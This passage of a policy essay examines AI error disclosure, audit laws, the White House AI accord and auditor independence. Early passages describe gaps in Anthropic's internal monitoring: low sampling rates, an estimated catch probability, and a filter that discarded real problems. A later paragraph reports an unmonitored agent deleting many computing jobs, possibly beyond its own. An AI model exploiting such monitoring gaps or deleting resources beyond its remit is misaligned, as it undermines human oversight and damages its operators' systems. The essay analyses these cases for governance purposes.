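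Disclosure can also help outsiders decide which safeguards to examine more closely. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, lists how much of its staff's AI use the company monitors. One monitor covers 25% of potentially consequential actions in common coding tools, but 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involves tools. If that 0.2% is a random sample, the chance that the monitor would check at least one of 100 harmful actions by an agent in that traffic is about 18%. A second stage filters out false alarms, but the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems.

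Readers still depend on the company to choose what to disclose. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked whether a draft of the report's misalignment section left anything out. The model wrote that the section was largely faithful, but that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident that it could have described in outline. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the redaction. Mythos 5 has a conflict of interest in reviewing a report about Claude models because it is one, but it had access to the unredacted record, which the public does not have.

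### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include some medical devices and systems used for hiring or deciding who gets credit. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

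These rules would have made it hard to sell a high-risk system by citing a test on the wrong kind of text. But they don't set a minimum accuracy, and the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a rejected job applicant may never see them. A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically classed as high-risk. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

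California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

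That exception would probably protect Anthropic in the case of the missing filter, if its ignorance was reasonable. In February, it gave a risk a rating that it later thought was too low, but it didn't yet know about the gap. Without such an exception, companies might avoid saying anything specific about risk. But the exception may also make it legally safer for a company not to know about a problem, unless a court decides that it should have looked.

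### What a usable error statement contains

An error rate is of little use unless the reader knows how it was measured. That requires at least six details, and the cases above show what happens when one is missing.

| Item | What it should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the system was doing, and what counted as an error | "Severe" could mean a wrong dose or only a wrong date |
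| Population | Whose records, questions or texts were in the test | Workado's figure came from research abstracts |
| Model version | The exact model, instructions and filters | A later version may make different errors |
| Denominator | How many outputs someone checked | No severe errors in 300 summaries is much weaker evidence than none in 300,000 |
| Uncertainty | The range of error rates compatible with the result | A small test can give a low rate by luck |
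| Measurer | Who checked the outputs, and who paid them | The maker gains from a good result |

For example, the maker of an imaginary medical product might write: "Two outside doctors checked 3,000 summaries that version 4.2 wrote of adult patients' records from three hospitals. They found six errors that could have led to the wrong treatment, a rate of 0.2% (95% confidence interval 0.07% to 0.44%). We paid them a fixed fee." This is less impressive than "fewer than 1 in 100,000", but a hospital that produced 50,000 summaries a year could use it to estimate that it would see roughly 35 to 220 serious errors, and to decide how much checking its staff should do.

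The disclosure for an AI-text detector needs two error rates, one for the AI-written texts it misses and one for the human-written texts it flags as AI-written. The records that the FTC ordered Workado to keep suggest that it would also be useful to disclose what the maker did to keep test examples out of the training data, because a model may do unusually well on examples it has already seen.

### The case against disclosure duties

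One objection to requiring companies to report known errors is that it rewards those that don't look for them. The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. Readers could easily conclude that Anthropic has the worst safeguards, when it may only have looked harder or been more honest.

Some errors can't be fully investigated because the company kept no record. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that an unmonitored agent had deleted many computing jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

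The best reply is to require companies to look for errors as well as disclose them, as Sarbanes-Oxley does for weaknesses in financial controls. Managers can't avoid reporting a weakness by skipping the assessment, because skipping it is also illegal. A similar rule could require AI developers to keep specified logs, examine a random sample and report how many they examined. The Workado order applies a weaker version of this idea. The company doesn't have to find out how well its detector works, but it can't advertise the detector's accuracy unless it does.

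There is some evidence that warnings can work if people see them at the right moment, which partly answers the objection that nobody reads disclosures. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right, though they still accepted some of its mistakes. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. If a small change in wording matters that much, a general notice that AI can make mistakes probably does very little.

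A system card is even further from the moment someone decides whether to trust an answer. But most patients don't read drug labels closely either, and the labels still help them because doctors and pharmacists do. Error statements for AI would probably matter most to hospital buyers, insurers and auditors, who can compare products and refuse to buy one. In the Workado case, one careful reader of the students' results could have spotted the problem for everyone else.

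Companies also worry that disclosure will help attackers. This is a good reason to delay some details, since announcing the missing filter while it was still off would have been reckless. Anthropic has also withheld specific ways of evading its internal monitoring, partly to keep them out of the data used to train future models. The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason to say nothing once a fault has been fixed, and before then the company could tell an outside auditor.

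## What laws and agreements ask of auditors

An audit law requires a company to have an outsider examine it, not just to report what it knows, as a disclosure law does. By December 2026, Illinois had passed an audit law for frontier developers, six companies had promised the White House that they would hire auditors, and the European Union had a code of practice that called for outside evaluators. These arrangements are too new to have much of a record, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

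### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit results online and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

The law is unusually exact about what the auditor must calculate. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor finds the share of each group that the tool selects, then compares it with the group that does best:

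impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 120 of 300 women (40%). The impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The auditor calculates the ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

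Anyone with the same data would calculate the same ratio, which isn't true of the results of most AI audits. But a Local Law 144 audit covers very little. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 satisfies it by publishing the figure (though the employer may be breaking other laws). The audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that chose at random would score very well.

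The law applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply because its managers give enough weight to other factors. Researchers who looked for published audits found few, but a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because outsiders can't see how an employer uses its software. In 2025 the state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement and criticised its reliance on complaints. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved or that it wasn't audited.

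The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, thinks the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses it as an example of how a badly designed scheme can miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The formula worked as intended, but employers had too much say over whether they had to use it.

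### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document is two pages long, one of them for signatures. It commits each company to four layers of control:

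1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

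Listed companies check their financial controls in a similar way, but the law requires them to. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility of turning it into law later.

The auditor's task is also narrow. The accord, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for an assessment of whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully say yes about controls that are far too weak. For example, the Anthropic monitor that checks only 0.2% of most internal traffic involving tools is operating as intended if Anthropic chose that rate.

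The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. They agreed to announce a plan for their technical controls by the same day and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that January date to review their compliance.

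Under these deadlines, an auditor may start work a month before there are any standards to check against. That could be useful if the auditor points out gaps while the company can still fill them. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work, which was part of the problem with Arthur Andersen at Enron.

The accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what counts as independence. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with almost any outside firm for almost any amount of work.

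At least two companies had already made arrangements that seem to meet the accord. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling the accord, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that plausible. They can fulfil the accord and still fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised, because the accord does not cover access. Anthropic already had METR working inside the company, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

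### Illinois and the other states

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act became law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Any frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Most of the act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), developers will also have to publish summaries of the audits.

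The revenue threshold spares small firms the expense of an audit. It also exempts a company with little revenue but a very capable model, even though the danger from a model doesn't depend on its maker's revenue.

The act's other requirements determine what an auditor will check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act closely follows the laws in California and New York. Under those laws, a large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. A compliance audit therefore largely checks whether the developer followed the framework it wrote.

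*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that New York's law rewards frameworks that are easy to comply with over frameworks that reduce risk, because a developer that promises little is less likely to break its promises. It also objects that a developer can satisfy the law equally well with rigorous evaluators or with "cursory tick-box consultants".

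Illinois's audit requirement makes the first problem more visible but doesn't solve it. Such an audit might still have caught Anthropic's missing bioweapon filter, because the company had said it was using that safeguard.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins (2026) give the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues guessed that a moderately thorough audit would cost about $1 million too, so a company would save little or nothing by paying the fine instead. But the fine would hardly ruin the company, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

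California may go further. In late November, its governor asked for action within 30 days on bills that would require outside oversight of large developers and let the state shut down systems in an emergency, according to a headline in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An auditor's bad report would carry much more weight if it could lead to a shutdown rather than a fine.

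### Federal plans and the European code

American proposals differ on who should assess AI models. CDT describes some that call for audits of particular uses, such as hiring, and others that would create a market of licensed private "independent verification organisations" to certify models. Other proposals would have one official body test or approve models before release, and some would place outsiders inside the companies.

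The Trump administration's testing scheme predates the accord. On 2 June 2026 the president signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. It provides for classified benchmarks of AI models and a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier systems. On 9 September a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process for giving the government early access.

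Governments have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published test of hacking ability could teach people to hack, and developers could train their models on it. These reasons don't apply to the rules of the testing scheme. Unless people know which models the government tests and what happens after a bad result, they can't tell whether the lack of a government objection to a release means anything.

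The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would place outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI supports it and that Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. The bill had not become law as of late November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

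A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the act would turn independent verification into a profession, as happened with financial auditing. It says insurers could then cover the risks of frontier AI, which they can't easily do now because they have no trusted outsider to assess catastrophic risks. That may be too hopeful, because insurers base prices on how often losses happen, and an auditor who doesn't know how many flaws its methods miss can't provide a reliable figure. The act might still help by giving auditors enough work to learn how many flaws they miss.

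The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about outside evaluation than the accord is. Companies can choose to sign it, usually to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models for severe risks, and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator but couldn't find one.

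The second exception is realistic because there are so few evaluators, but it also gives a company a reason not to look very hard for one. To discourage this, the code sets an expectation of a genuine search, such as a public call for applicants.

The table compares four of these schemes. It leaves out the June order because its framework is unpublished, and the FRONTIER Act because it may change before it becomes law.

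| | Local Law 144 | Illinois act | White House accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | One hiring tool | The developer's compliance with the act | The developer's controls | A model's severe risks |
| Criteria | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The act and, largely, the developer's own framework | Whether controls operate "as intended" | The code's standards for evaluations |
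| Access | Data on who was selected or how they scored | Little detail on how to provide it securely | Undefined | "Adequate" access, information and time |
| Who pays | Usually the employer or the tool's seller | The developer | Undefined, but the developer does the hiring | Undefined, but the developer arranges it |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | Summary | No duty to publish; reports go to a board committee | Results go to the EU's AI Office |
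| If the company doesn't comply | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No legal penalty | Possible enforcement under the AI Act |

None of these schemes automatically stops a company from using a model or tool that gets a bad result. Fines for skipping audits can make companies do them, but someone still has to decide what should change in response to the results.

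Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing and supported the Illinois act, argues that audit rules require security and privacy without specifying how to achieve them. MINT Research quotes her proposal for an enclave, a protected computing environment where auditors can work on sensitive material but not remove it. She calls this a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". If lawmakers let each company decide how to protect its material, a company that wants to limit auditors' access can claim that anything more would be insecure.

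### Who counts as independent

Evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. In September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and that frontier companies should not own or govern them. It also says that evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company they assess.

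The last condition would exclude some firms that AI companies already use. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership with the company in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture would lose a valuable relationship if it fell out with Anthropic, though it may still do honest work.

The forum also wants each company to use several evaluators and to let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This is sensible, because if two assessors reach different conclusions from the same evidence, readers learn how much the result depends on judgement.

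In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, is full of loopholes. He says its employment check misses people who recently worked for the company, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. The standard requires evaluators to disclose partial ownership by a competitor, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He also says that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

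Most of these gaps look easy to close. For example, rules could require evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they assessed, and donors to list their investments. Bak-Coleman's other complaint, that evaluators depend on the company for future access, is harder to fix because disclosing that dependence doesn't remove it.

Political trust is a separate problem. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has many supporters in AI safety. These ties don't make an evaluator's findings wrong, but if officials distrust the few groups with the most experience, they may prefer firms with fewer such ties and less knowledge of frontier models.

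### Should auditors need accreditation?

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues for accreditation, an outside check on auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Desai's article discloses this connection.

She argues that without common standards, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and customers couldn't tell them apart. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a good report. Buyers may take it as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the main risks were outside that scope. She wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain their methods and face independent checks on quality.

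Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another auditing firm, adds the economic argument that rules protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals who do less work. This argument is also self-interested, but Gujarat's pollution audits, which were cheap and often false, show that such undercutting is a real danger.

People who don't sell audits have made similar proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for one body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies currently test their own models or choose who does. This goes further than Desai's proposal, since accreditation alone would still let a company pick the most lenient firm on the approved list. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) examines whether AI assurance should become a profession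 and describes current work as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

An accrediting body can check that an auditor has no shares in a developer and keeps proper records, but it can't yet check that the auditor uses a method known to find hidden flaws, because nobody has established one. If accreditation rewards good paperwork, it may favour large accounting and security firms over small research groups that understand the models better. Desai accepts that neither kind of expertise is enough on its own. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls and evidence.

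She points to one attempt to combine them. The American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company have paired SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeating the tests helps account for changes to the agents, although a developer can change an agent many times between tests.

An accrediting body could also use auditing games as a practical exam and publish each firm's error rates. The games have weaknesses, but buyers would know more than they do now.

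The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out a slower approach for the UK, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. This avoids writing immature methods into a formal scheme, but meanwhile companies can hire any assessor they like. The government that published the roadmap has since left office.

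### The case against compulsory audits

The simplest objection to requiring audits is their cost. Desai warns that if audits are too expensive for small developers, there will be gaps across the market. This argument isn't strong for the largest companies, since a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the Illinois act requires to have one. It would be stronger if lawmakers extended the requirement to firms that build ordinary products on other companies' models.

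Compulsory audits could also protect large companies from competition. Broadband Breakfast reports that CDT has warned of "regulatory moats", rules that established firms can afford and newcomers can't. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is a reason to look closely at whom the final rules would cover, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's motive is to limit competition.

Scarce expertise is a more serious problem. Tech Policy Press describes many assessors as relatively small organisations, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If every large developer needs an auditor by the same date, the best groups will have to turn some developers down or do less for each. The rest of the work will go to firms still learning how to audit. Illinois gives companies until 2028, which leaves some time to train people. The accord's deadline of less than a month is too short for that, though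 companies only have to hire an auditor by then.

A law can also require audit methods that soon go out of date. Krywko notes that AI systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is still very hard to build a test that measures what the assessor intends, and that people don't agree on which risks matter most. New York's formula has stayed the same while employers have started using very different software. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying the question an audit must answer and letting a technical body update the methods, but then the quality of audits would depend on that body and on who lobbies it.

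The strongest objection is that a weak audit may be worse than none, because people relax when they hear someone has checked. Miranda Bogen, who founded CDT's AI Governance Lab, calls such audits "checkbox compliance". Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, blames vague language, which lets an assessment look rigorous while it ignores the real risks. She also says no single method of assessment works alone. CDT also worries that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes, so a company could pass every audit while its products discriminate against people.

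This is a good argument against vague audits, but a weaker one against requiring audits. Without a law, companies can still commission narrow assessments and advertise them. A law could at least require auditors to state what they examined, what they left out and what the company refused to show them.

Bogen said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Those tools might include a duty to fix the faults that auditors find, or a regulator who can delay a release until the company has fixed them. Under the accord, a committee of the company's own board decides whether to delay a release.
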